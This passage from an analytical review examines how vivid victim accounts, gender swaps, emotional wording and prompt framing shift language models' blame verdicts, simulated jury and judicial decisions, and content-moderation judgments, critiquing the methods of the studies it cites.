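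> log odds of blame = a + b₁(poster is a woman) + b₂(other party is a woman) + b₃(both are women) + u(post)

For GPT-5 mini, b₂ is 2.22, which multiplies the odds of a blame verdict by about 9.2 (e raised to the power 2.22). If the model blames the poster half the time when the other party is a man, the odds are 1, and multiplying them by 9.2 makes blame about 90% likely. But few posts are that evenly balanced. By the regression's estimate, a typical post about two men has roughly a 1 in 17,000 chance of a blame verdict from GPT-5 mini, and nine times those odds is still only about 1 in 1,900. The other party's gender can therefore change the verdict in borderline cases but rarely in clear ones. The rise from 14% to 23% is a better measure of how often verdicts would change in practice.

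Some of the changed verdicts must be due to chance. When GPT-5 mini read an identical text five times, its answers matched the majority verdict 90 to 93% of the time, and changing the other party's gender altered 12% of its verdicts. But random changes should go in both directions equally often. When the other party was changed to a woman, 2,263 verdicts turned against the poster and 447 turned in the poster's favour.

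Changing one partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, or the reverse, as in the university case. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were explicitly not about romance. The effect remained in all four models but shrank, with odds ratios between about 2.1 and 4.2. The models were also somewhat more lenient towards women who posted, whose odds of being blamed were 9 to 52% lower. In every model, the poster's gender had a weaker effect than the other party's, even though the models had been asked to judge only the poster.

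A changed verdict shows that a model is inconsistent, but not which of its two verdicts is wrong. Forum readers had blamed about 20% of these posters, while Llama blamed only 8%. Readers had blamed 44% of the posters whom Llama blamed only after the other party was changed to a woman, compared with 17% of those for whom its verdict never changed. So changing the other party to a woman sometimes moved Llama towards the readers' verdict, and its leniency when the other party was a man may have been the mistake. Sharma and colleagues did not ask people to judge the rewritten posts, so it is unknown whether human readers would show the same asymmetry.

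### More harmed, more deserving

Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the other party from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, using about 15% of the posts. Although changing a person's gender adds no injury to the story, the models rated women higher than men in the same situation on harm suffered (by 0.29 to 0.47 points). They also rated women higher on sympathy (0.42 to 0.50) and on how reasonable their conduct had been (0.29 to 0.49), and lower on responsibility for the conflict.

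In most of the models, these rating changes were larger where the verdict had turned against the poster. With male posters, GPT-5 mini's sympathy rating rose by 0.69 points in the cases that flipped to blame and by 0.41 in those where the poster stayed cleared. Its harm rating rose by 0.49 and 0.27 points, respectively. The DeepSeek model showed hardly any such link. These are correlations, and the models gave the ratings in answer to a separate prompt, so a model's reading of the post may have shaped both its rating and its verdict. The rise in harm ratings is still notable because nothing in the text had made the harm worse. If a model rates the same conduct as more harmful to a woman, it is adding severity that the post doesn't describe.

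This makes the heater pair harder to interpret, because only the vivid text reveals that the tenant is a woman. A model might blame the landlord more after reading about Ruth Keller because of her gender, even if the description of her terror had no effect.

Models also show the virtuous victim effect, rating a person as more moral merely because someone wronged her. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models with a story about Lucia, a student whose classmate Ariana borrows her iPad and returns it. In the victim version, Ariana then breaks it. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales.

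Every model rated Lucia more favorably when Ariana broke the iPad, even though Lucia behaves identically in both versions. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaged about 1.1. Liu reports an increase of 0.5 in the original human experiment and cites a hypothesis that people do this because seeing a victim as moral motivates them to help her and to punish whoever harmed her. If models worked the same way, they would blame Ariana more when they rated Lucia higher, but Liu did not ask them how much Ariana was to blame.

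The evidence is also limited because each average comes from ten answers to one story. Averaging reduces the noise for that story but doesn't show how the models would judge others. Ten answers may be too few to give a reliable average even for one story. When Liu asked Gemini to set damages in an employment case, its awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

In another of Liu's stories, a man assaults a woman at a party. People rated her 1.1 points higher than a woman who had simply gone home, but only 0.2 points higher if she had first agreed to intimacy and then wanted to stop. Liu reports that the models did not penalize her for earlier consent. However, only the two ChatGPT models gave usable answers to both assault versions, and both gave the maximum score of 9 each time, so a penalty would have been hard to detect.

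Both heater texts contain a victim, so the virtuous victim effect would make the tenant seem more moral in each. The effect would differ between them only if a model treated Ruth as more of a victim than the unnamed tenant.

### The same dispute in another voice

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changed how the story was told and left the people in it alone. They took 2,939 posts from the same forum and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make eleven altered versions of each. Four older models then put the fault on the poster, on the other party, on everyone or on no one, or asked for more information. The alterations fall into three groups. Trivial edits removed a sentence, changed a minor detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Point-of-view edits removed the forum's slang and retold the dispute in the first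 or third person. Persuasion cues added a line meant to push the blame one way or the other.

| Model | Trivial edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

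The first three columns are flip rates. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the trivial edits as harmless because their 7.5% flip rate falls within the range of the models' noise floors, but this is probably too generous. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the unchanged text did not all agree, whereas a flip means that one new answer differs from the majority of those three. A single answer differs from the majority less often than three answers fail to agree, perhaps a third to two thirds as often. Trivial edits therefore probably do change some verdicts, and in GPT-4.1 their flip rate exceeds even the published noise floor. Adding one irrelevant sentence changed 8.1% of verdicts. The extra sentences about Ruth would have to change more verdicts than that, and also exceed the noise floor, before anyone could attribute the effect to their vividness.

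The point-of-view edits had a much larger effect. The instructions for the third-person version (27.3%) were to use "clear and neutral language", which removed much of the narrator's emotional tone. This version is the closest these studies come to turning a vivid account into a plain one. The models' verdicts shifted mainly from blaming a single person to blaming everyone or no one. But the rewrite also removed the narrator's voice and slang, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the question. For the original posts, the models chose among the forum's own labels, while for the retold versions they said who was "at fault" or "in the wrong". The 24.3% therefore includes the effects of changing both the story's wording and the question's.

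The persuasion cues had smaller effects, which for DeepSeek and Qwen were close to the noise floor or below it. Across all posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the poster alone by 1.9 percentage points, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva had expected it to lower that share. One poster had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models originally found no one at fault, but three blamed him after the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". A line reporting that most people thought the poster had overreacted raised the share of verdicts against the poster alone by 4.3 points.

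None of these cues describes anyone's suffering. The "victim pattern" cue presents the poster as the victim of someone who has "done this kind of thing before". This accusation adds a new fact about the other party, and a judge could reasonably give it some weight.

### Feelings in the wrongdoer and in the judge

Emotional language in a case may describe the person being judged instead of the victim. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, started with 4,678 short descriptions of contested acts, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter. GPT-5.1 wrote two more versions of each, one giving the narrator a positive emotion and the other a negative one. The puppy buyer is "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable the act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

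Qwen3-8B, a small model, shifted the most: its ratings rose by 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only 0.12 and −0.24. Gemini 3 Flash rated the acts slightly less acceptable with either kind of emotion, and two other models rated them slightly more acceptable when the narrator felt bad. The headline figure of 1.2 therefore seems to greatly overstate how sensitive the stronger models are to emotion words.

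Another test used groups of four claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to buy dinner because it is your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion made Llama 3.1 8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1.

Some of the emotions that Saim and Jiang regard as incidental to the act are evidence about the wrongdoer. One of their templates begins "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive, and motives properly affect blame. Someone who cuts a teenager off from the internet out of anger has a worse reason than someone who does it out of love. The models rated acts as more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse, although it is a negative emotion, and tended to rate them as less acceptable when the narrator felt relief. Both results make sense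 if a model treats the feeling as a sign of what the narrator thinks of the act. Acceptability is a judgment of the act, so in Malle and colleagues' terms it is closer to wrongness than to blame.

Four people rated 100 of the same situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without emotion, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four showed the pattern typical of the models, with higher ratings for positive emotions and lower ratings for negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that emotion shifts models' ratings systematically but not people's. Four raters are too few to establish that, particularly since their changes under negative emotion ranged from −0.26 to +0.85 points. The human increase with positive emotions, 0.20 points, is also larger than GPT-5.1's, so any gap between models and people is mainly between small models and people.

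The emotion can also be the judge's own, as in the experiment that showed people a film of a bully. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried to produce something similar in several open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They either prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling angry or steered its activations along a direction associated with angry text. The models then read short cases of negligence and wrongdoing, including a housing safety failure. In another case, a used-car salesman sells a car he knows has a hidden defect, and the customer later pays $1,000 to repair it. The models rated on five-point scales how much they agreed that the person should be blamed and that the punishment should be severe.

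When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, steering towards anger tended to increase blame and punishment. Without that reasoning, the increase was weaker, absent or reversed in some models. This is nearly the opposite of the film experiment, where anger had less effect on people who expected to justify their answers. Tak and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model can rationalise the emotion it has been given, though they also found large differences between models. Two versions of the Olmo model, for example, barely responded to the angry prompt but shifted considerably under steering.

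The prompt results are harder to interpret, because the model may only be playing a role. In an example from Tak and colleagues, a model prompted to be afraid had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble that would save either three or five. It calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, then chose to save one because it was supposed to be frightened, though even the gamble's worse outcome would have saved more. That answer reflects obedience to the prompt more than impaired judgment. Activation steering gives no such instruction, so it is better evidence that an anger-like internal state can raise blame.

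However, Tak and colleagues introduced the anger themselves. They did not test whether a moving account of a victim would produce the same internal state.

### The question changes the answer

A model's verdict also depends on how someone asks for it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their four models unaltered posts and tested three changes to the instructions. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Sending the post with no instructions changed 55%, and in a larger sample it cut the share of verdicts blaming only the poster from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many of the replies given without instructions offered sympathy or practical advice instead of a judgment.

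The 55% is a rough figure, because another model had to sort the free-form replies into verdicts and agreed with each of two human raters only about half the time. The other two figures can't be compared directly with the flip rates for edited stories, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced this sample to contain equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the most stable. The balanced sample therefore has a larger share of verdicts that change easily, which inflates the apparent effect of the instructions. Even so, a change of format can clearly hide a small effect of vividness.

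The wording of a prompt can also encourage the shift that a study is meant to measure. Saim and Jiang put all three versions of each situation into a single prompt and told the models to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". A model could easily infer that the emotions were supposed to matter. The judgments might have differed less if each version had been presented separately, as it would be to a deployed judge.

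Reasoning before answering did not solve these problems. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's balanced sample. Three of the four models in Sharma and colleagues' study also reasoned first, including GPT-5 mini, which had the largest odds ratio.

### Four routes from victim to blame

Research on people has identified four ways a vivid description of a victim can increase blame: readers infer worse harm, feel anger or sympathy, see the victim as more credible or deserving, or find the story easier to picture and recall. Studies of language models support some of these more strongly than others.

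Sharma and colleagues offer the best evidence that models assign more blame because they infer more harm. The models they tested rated women as more harmed by the same conduct, and these ratings tended to rise most where the verdict changed to blame. But the ratings of harm, sympathy and deservingness moved together, so the results fit all three explanations about equally well. An experiment that changed one of these factors and held the other two constant could tell the explanations apart.

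Tak and colleagues provide evidence for the second half of the route, that an anger-like state leads to harsher judgment. The feelings in Saim and Jiang's texts belong to the wrongdoer, so their results are better explained by what those feelings imply about motive and conscience than by a reaction to a victim. That explanation doesn't apply to a vivid account of Ruth's fear, which gives no information about her landlord's conscience.

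Liu's results support the deservingness route up to, but not including, its effect on blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results concern credibility, mostly the narrator's. Their models seemed to treat people who insisted on their own innocence as less credible, and it is an open question whether they would do the same to a victim who dwelt on her own suffering. If so, a vivid first-person account could lower the wrongdoer's blame. The heater text avoids that risk by describing Ruth in the third person.

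The fourth route has almost no support from any of the five. The neutral third-person rewrites may have made disputes harder to picture, but they changed too much else to test this route.

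## Sympathy in tests of models as judges and jurors

In simulated court cases, unlike forum disputes, the law settles which facts count. In the two most carefully designed experiments with such cases, language models mostly ignored how likeable a party was. Models were less consistent when they had to pick a charge, estimate guilt or set compensation. None of these experiments compared a plain account of a victim's suffering with a vivid one, so they provide only indirect evidence about the heater case.

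### One war-crimes appeal, two defendants

The best evidence against the worry comes from a test that human judges did badly on. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting war crimes because he supported an army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his support was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

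The experiment used a 2 × 2 design, independently varying the earlier decision the judges received and the defendant. Half the judges received a decision holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one holding that it was necessary, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's later conduct was relevant to what the statute required.

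Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In fact the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the defendant's character had a large one. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. These are the convictions upheld:

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Federal judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
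|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 4 of 10 | 91% | 25 of 25 |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 7 of 7 | 92% | 24 of 25 |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 5 of 6 | 60% | 20 of 25 |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 7 of 8 | 61% | 18 of 25 |

(Posner and Saran state the first two GPT-4o counts outright. The other entries follow from the differences and regression results they publish.)

GPT-4o upheld the likeable defendant's conviction in 45 of 50 runs and the unlikeable defendant's in 42 of 50. That difference could easily be due to chance. Human judges showed the opposite pattern, upholding the conviction in 9 of 16 cases for the likeable defendant and 14 of 15 for the unlikeable one. Fifty runs per defendant could miss a small effect, but probably not one as large as the judges'.

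Precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the claim that GPT-4o applied it correctly is generous. GPT-4o upheld 49 of 50 convictions when the precedent favoured upholding and 38 of 50 when the precedent favoured reversal, so it went against the second precedent about three times out of four. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, perhaps because most real appeals fail.

The judges' result is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Nearly all the effect of sympathy comes from the ten judges in the first row, six of whom reversed. Where precedent favoured reversal, the judges treated the two men about the same. The finding that they neglected precedent has held up better. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) found no effect of precedent among 299 judges in seven countries.

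The 91 students come from a follow-up, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024). Like GPT-4o, they responded to the law and not to the defendant. Posner and Saran take this resemblance as a sign that GPT-4o is the worse judge, because few people would prefer a student to a professional judge. They have in mind legal realism, which values a judge's willingness to depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Whatever its merits in general, the argument is weak here, because reversing a conviction on the ground that the defendant later joined a reconciliation commission does not correct a flaw in the law of aiding and abetting.

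The written reasons did not reveal the bias. The judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character, even though their decisions varied with it. GPT-4o's reasons didn't mention it either, so an auditor who read only the opinions would have found the judges and GPT-4o equally impartial.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about Ruth Keller's landlord. The accused was the party described as likeable or unlikeable, so sympathy would have made a judge more lenient, not harsher. GPT-4o also had to decide only a narrow question about the elements of a crime, not how much the defendant was to blame.

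### Other models and other instructions

When Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 runs with the same random seeds, 24 decisions changed, which gives an idea of the noise. Raising or lowering the temperature made no significant difference.

They also tried newer models. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the judgment, which averaged about 164,000 words, was too long for it. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also received summaries, and sympathy affected neither model's decisions. Four other models received the full documents. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either of two temperatures. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one temperature.

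Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries left out the subtle cues about character, so only the newer models could detect them. But by their own account, the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. The models themselves may differ, or reading the full judgment may change how a model handles everything else. The reversed result for Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggests that some of these effects are noise.

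GPT-4o was hard to push towards the judges' behaviour. When asked to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three of the versions and 17 in the fourth. When told that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is, it described Horvat's reconciliation work as irrelevant. As a side effect, the instruction eliminated the influence of precedent.

In another attempt, GPT-4o read Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 thought experiment in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. The model predicted that two of the judges would reverse Horvat's conviction and one would abstain. But when told to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", it gave policy reasons for the same result it had reached as a formalist.

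GPT-4o responded measurably to sympathy under only one instruction. When asked to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, it was more likely to agree with the conviction if the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran say this brings GPT-4o closer to the human judges, but the effect they describe is in the opposite direction from the judges'.

### A car accident with an injured plaintiff

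A second experiment is closer to the heater case because it varied how likeable the injured person was. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a dispute between Beatrice Parker, severely injured in a car crash, and the friend who had been driving. An earlier ruling had put her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Nebraska law would allow the full sum, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

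Half the judges sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where a standard has courts work out which state is most closely connected to the dispute and use that state's law. The experimenters took this to be the state where both parties lived. The experimenters also varied where the accident happened and whether Parker or the driver was more sympathetic, using details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs.

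Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the human judges, and at best weak evidence that the law did. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that those judges reached the expected legal answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, whichever party was more likeable. It did so again when it was told that this was an experiment and that it should consider sympathy directly.

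| Model | Expected legal answer | Followed rule and standard equally | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | Yes | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | Yes | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | No | None |
| GPT-4o | 90% | No | None |
| o4-mini | 79% | Yes | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | No | None |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Yes | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | No | None |

This is good evidence that a likeable plaintiff does not sway these models on this kind of question. It is weaker evidence that they resist sympathy better than people do, since the human judges resisted it too. The runs also repeat a single case, and Posner and Saran agree that the runs are more like many answers from one respondent than answers from many judges.

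The judges seemed to care about something outside the law. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of decisions, although the law called for it in 46%. They fell short by 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and by 17 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran suspect that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly hurt woman most of her damages, and that the looser standard made it easier to avoid doing so. GPT-4o and both Llama models also avoided the cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

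Every version of the case contained the same gruesome account of Parker's injuries. If that account contributed to the dislike of the cap, then a victim's suffering affected some models' decisions in a way that the sympathy variable could not measure. A version that described the injuries plainly would have shown whether the account had this effect.

### When the defendant addresses the jury

*JuryBench* tests models as jurors, who have more latitude than judges deciding a point of law. It contains 500 invented criminal cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play 12 jurors of different backgrounds and political views for each case. The models chose "not guilty" or one of several charges, with and without a statement from the defendant. A legal expert rated the severity of every possible verdict from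 0 (not guilty) to 15.

Most verdicts stayed the same, and the rest moved in both directions. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Milder after statement | Harsher | Unchanged | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | 80% | −0.55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19% | 12% | 69% | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 7% | 86% | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 82% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | 78% | +0.39 |
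| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | 70% | +0.59 |

Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average, although the statements were written to win an acquittal or a lesser charge. The average shifts are small on a 15-point scale. Wu reports no noise floor, and some of the change is presumably due to chance.

The statements also combined emotion with factual claims. In one case, a woman accused of killing her partner with a single stab wound tells the jury that she was terrified and is sorry beyond words, but also that he came at her with a bottle. The claim about the bottle is evidence of self-defence, so a juror who convicts her of a lesser offence after hearing it may be reasoning well. A juror who convicts her of a more serious offence may have noticed a contradiction, which is the reason some of the simulated jurors gave.

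To look at emotion separately, Wu had the expert rate each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional power and for remorse, and fitted this equation for each model:

> reduction in severity = a + b₁(emotional power) + b₂(remorse) + b₃

Background fit measures whether the defendant's background would appeal to a juror of that political leaning. More emotional statements went with milder verdicts in a modest majority of models, but with harsher ones in some, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse helped the defendant with the DeepSeek and Gemini models and hurt with Grok, whose simulated jurors often took regret as an admission. About half the models barely responded to remorse. In a second equation that allowed the factors to interact, emotion and remorse together went with milder verdicts, reliably so in eight models, while either one alone tended to go with harsher verdicts.

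These correlations come from comparing different statements, not from rewriting one statement with more or less feeling. A case that suits an emotional appeal may also have a stronger defence.

Background fit had the most consistent effect. Jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds suited their own politics, and one juror played by GPT-5 mini explained that "as a mother" she felt deep compassion. This resembles the bias Bandes worries about, in which jurors sympathise with people like themselves. But the prompt gave each model a detailed persona, told it that the persona's background might affect the decision, and told it to pay special attention to the defendant's speech. Some of the measured bias therefore comes from following the prompt, and a moderation or grading model with no persona might show less.

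Wu gave 25 of the cases to 12 people without legal training. They kept their verdict 70% of the time, made it milder 13% of the time and harsher 17%, much like the models. More emotional statements were associated with milder verdicts, and more remorseful ones with harsher verdicts. But each person judged the same case twice in a row, which may have made them reluctant to change their verdicts.

A tearful defendant is not a tearful victim. Still, the results count against the simple assumption that moving language always helps the speaker.

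### Accusers and online anger

Whether a model believes the victim matters most when the case rests on the victim's word. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated Fraser and colleagues' (2023) mock-jury experiment on sexual assault. They varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations (one or five), and the time between the event and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged all 24 versions 32 times, giving 2,304 responses.

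The models put the probability of guilt at 64% on average, compared with 59% for the human jurors. Yet they returned a guilty verdict in only 21% of responses, compared with 49% for people. The models may have taken proof beyond reasonable doubt more literally. This gap between estimates and verdicts also means that a vivid description of the victim could raise a model's estimate of guilt considerably without changing its verdict, so a study that recorded only verdicts might miss the effect.

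Like the human jurors, the models rated White defendants as more likely to be guilty than Black ones, and they gave higher ratings when there were five allegations. Unlike race, allegations by additional accusers are arguably evidence of guilt, though many courts restrict their use. The models also gave higher ratings when the accuser had reported sooner, which the human jurors did not. Sun and colleagues found that some of that effect was explained by how strong the models rated the accuser's memory. As with Raiyan's distress ratings, the same model produced both the memory and guilt ratings, so it may simply have kept them consistent.

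The effect of a delay in coming forward is the clearest evidence in these courtroom tests that a detail about the accuser can change a judgment of guilt. The delay probably does this by affecting how credible the accuser seems. But a juror could reasonably think that it bears on how well the accuser remembers.

A defendant's dialect can also affect a model's judgment. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which models convicted defendants more often, and recommended harsher punishment, when the defendants spoke African American English. None of the texts mentioned race.

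Compensation is the only other kind of verdict that has been tested directly. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) gave five models the facts of 10,000 Chinese labour disputes and compared the models' awards with the courts'. The researchers then added statistics on public opinion from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, such as the number of comments on a topic like unpaid wages and the share that were negative.

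All five models initially awarded more than the court did, and they awarded even more after seeing the figures. DeepSeek V2.5 went from an average of 1.40 times the court's award to 1.48 times, and Farui-plus, a Chinese legal model, went from 1.85 times to 3.87 times. The increase resembles the result of the forum experiment in which reported public disapproval turned some verdicts against the poster.

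The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online anger, because the opinion figures replaced what Xie and colleagues call the "original judicial context" in the prompt. The first prompt had told the model to act as a judge applying labour law strictly, and removing that context could have inflated the awards by itself. A few cases can also dominate an average of ratios, since a modest error by the model becomes a very large multiple if the court awarded very little. One of the paper's measures divides by the model's original error, which may be close to zero, so its value of 560 for farui-plus is a poor guide to a typical case.

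### Does a clear rule keep sympathy out?

These findings may be compatible if sympathy sways models when they have discretion but not when a rule settles the case. Posner and Saran suggest a similar explanation for the war-crimes appeal, where the sympathy effects in newer models came mostly from versions in which precedent favoured reversal. In those versions, precedent conflicted with the models' tendency to uphold convictions, which may have allowed the defendant's character to influence the decision.

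Several other results fit this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer in every run of the car-accident case, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 14% of its JuryBench verdicts after a statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick followed Wyoming's rule more often than South Dakota's standard. The everyday blame verdicts, which shifted with the other party's gender, involved no legal rule.

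The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro do not fit this explanation, because both models were as consistent under the standard as under the rule. The standard may have left them little real choice, since state precedents pointed to the parties' shared home. But Posner and Saran read the same materials as allowing a court to decide otherwise, and one of the human judges gave a plausible argument for doing so. If they are right, the two models had discretion and sympathy still made no difference.

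Three results are hard to reconcile with the explanation that models respond to sympathy when the law leaves them discretion. Llama 4 Scout gave the expected answer in the accident case only half the time, so the law hardly constrained it, yet it did not respond to the likeable party. In the Chinese labour disputes, awards rose even though the law set fairly definite tests, such as whether the employer had paid the contractual wage, the minimum wage and overtime. Most models in JuryBench became harsher towards a defendant who asked for sympathy.

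The accident experiment can't settle the matter because the two states' laws differ in more than form. Wyoming's rule points to the place of the accident and South Dakota's standard to the parties' shared home, so a model that simply favors one of those answers will seem to follow one kind of law better. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the shared home every time, so its answers always matched the standard and never the rule.

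Another possible explanation, unrelated to discretion, is that models may resist sympathetic detail when it is a tiny part of what they read and respond to it when it is a large part. The war-crimes file contained a few lines about the defendant's character among long briefs and judgments. A JuryBench statement is about 15 sentences long and sits beside a short summary of the case. Ruth Keller's experience takes up most of the vivid heater text.

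To separate these explanations, a test would need to apply two kinds of law to the same facts. If a statute gave landlords 14 days to repair a heater and this landlord took 20, he broke the law regardless of what Ruth went through that night. If the statute required repair within a "reasonable" time, a judge would have to weigh the circumstances and might give her terror weight it should not have. Rating blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high" leaves even more to judgment, because no law defines the boundaries between the labels. If discretion is what allows sympathy to influence a judgment, a model could apply the 14-day rule perfectly and still blame the landlord more in the vivid version.

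## Victim accounts in content moderation and automated grading

In a court case, a model receives the victim's account as part of the file. In content moderation, the account usually arrives separately, in a report from the person the post targeted. In grading, it may be part of the text the model scores. The most relevant moderation audits show that models judge people more leniently when they tell the story in the first person, and tests of grading show that models tend to give emotional answers lower scores. None of these studies varied how vividly a victim described the same harm.

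### One insult, two reports

A moderator may read three texts: the post, the platform's policy and the report. Suppose Ruth Keller writes about her poisoning on a neighbourhood forum, and another member replies:

> Ruth Keller is a liar and a drama queen. Nobody here believes a word she says.

Ruth's flat report reads:

> This post insults me. It upset me and I didn't sleep for two nights.

Her vivid report reads:

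> I read this in bed and felt my stomach drop. For two nights I lay awake with the phone face down on the blanket, hearing those words in the voices of people I see every morning at the school gate.

The post and the harm are the same. Ruth was upset and lost two nights' sleep. Whether her distress matters depends on the rule. The clauses below are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative clause | Does Ruth's distress matter? | Facts that decide it |
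|---|---|---|
| No insults aimed at a private person | No | The words of the post; whether Ruth is a private person |
| No slurs against protected groups | No | The words of the post |
| No threats, including posts that would make a reasonable person fear for their safety | Only as a clue | What the post threatens; what Ruth knows about the writer |
| No targeted harassment, meaning repeated unwanted posts about one person | Only as a clue | How many posts there were; whether she asked the writer to stop |
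| Suspend the writer if a post that breaks the rules causes serious harm | Yes | How badly the post affected her, and for how long |

The reply's wording alone breaks the first rule, so a judge could decide that point without reading either report. The threat clause refers to a reasonable person, so Ruth's own fear is indirect evidence at best. If she added that the writer had twice waited outside her building, that would matter a great deal, however plainly she put it. A report can also reveal that this was the writer's tenth post about her in a week, which a moderator looking at one post can't see.

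Only the last clause makes the distress relevant, and the two reports are equal under that clause. A judge that suspends the writer after the vivid report but not after the flat one is responding to the report's wording. Even here, as with the landlord, the distress matters more to the penalty than to fault.

Real policies have many more clauses, and their number affects the verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models check whether an AI system's reply broke a rule. In one case the reply encouraged a user to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it checked a long rulebook containing that rule. Every model tested became less consistent as the rulebook grew, and the errors were almost always too lenient.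 If the same happens with posts, a judge that reads the whole policy might overlook the insult to Ruth. A vivid report could then correct the mistake by directing the judge back to the right clause, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### How a report reaches the judge

Some moderation systems don't use the victim's account at all. Automated filters can scan posts before anyone complains. On the messaging app Signal, several reports against an account trigger a check that its owner is human, according to *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), so the check apparently depends on the number of reports. Volunteer moderators of online communities receive complaints by direct message, email or bot and have broad discretion over them. If discretion is what allows sympathy to affect decisions, a moving account could influence these moderators the most.

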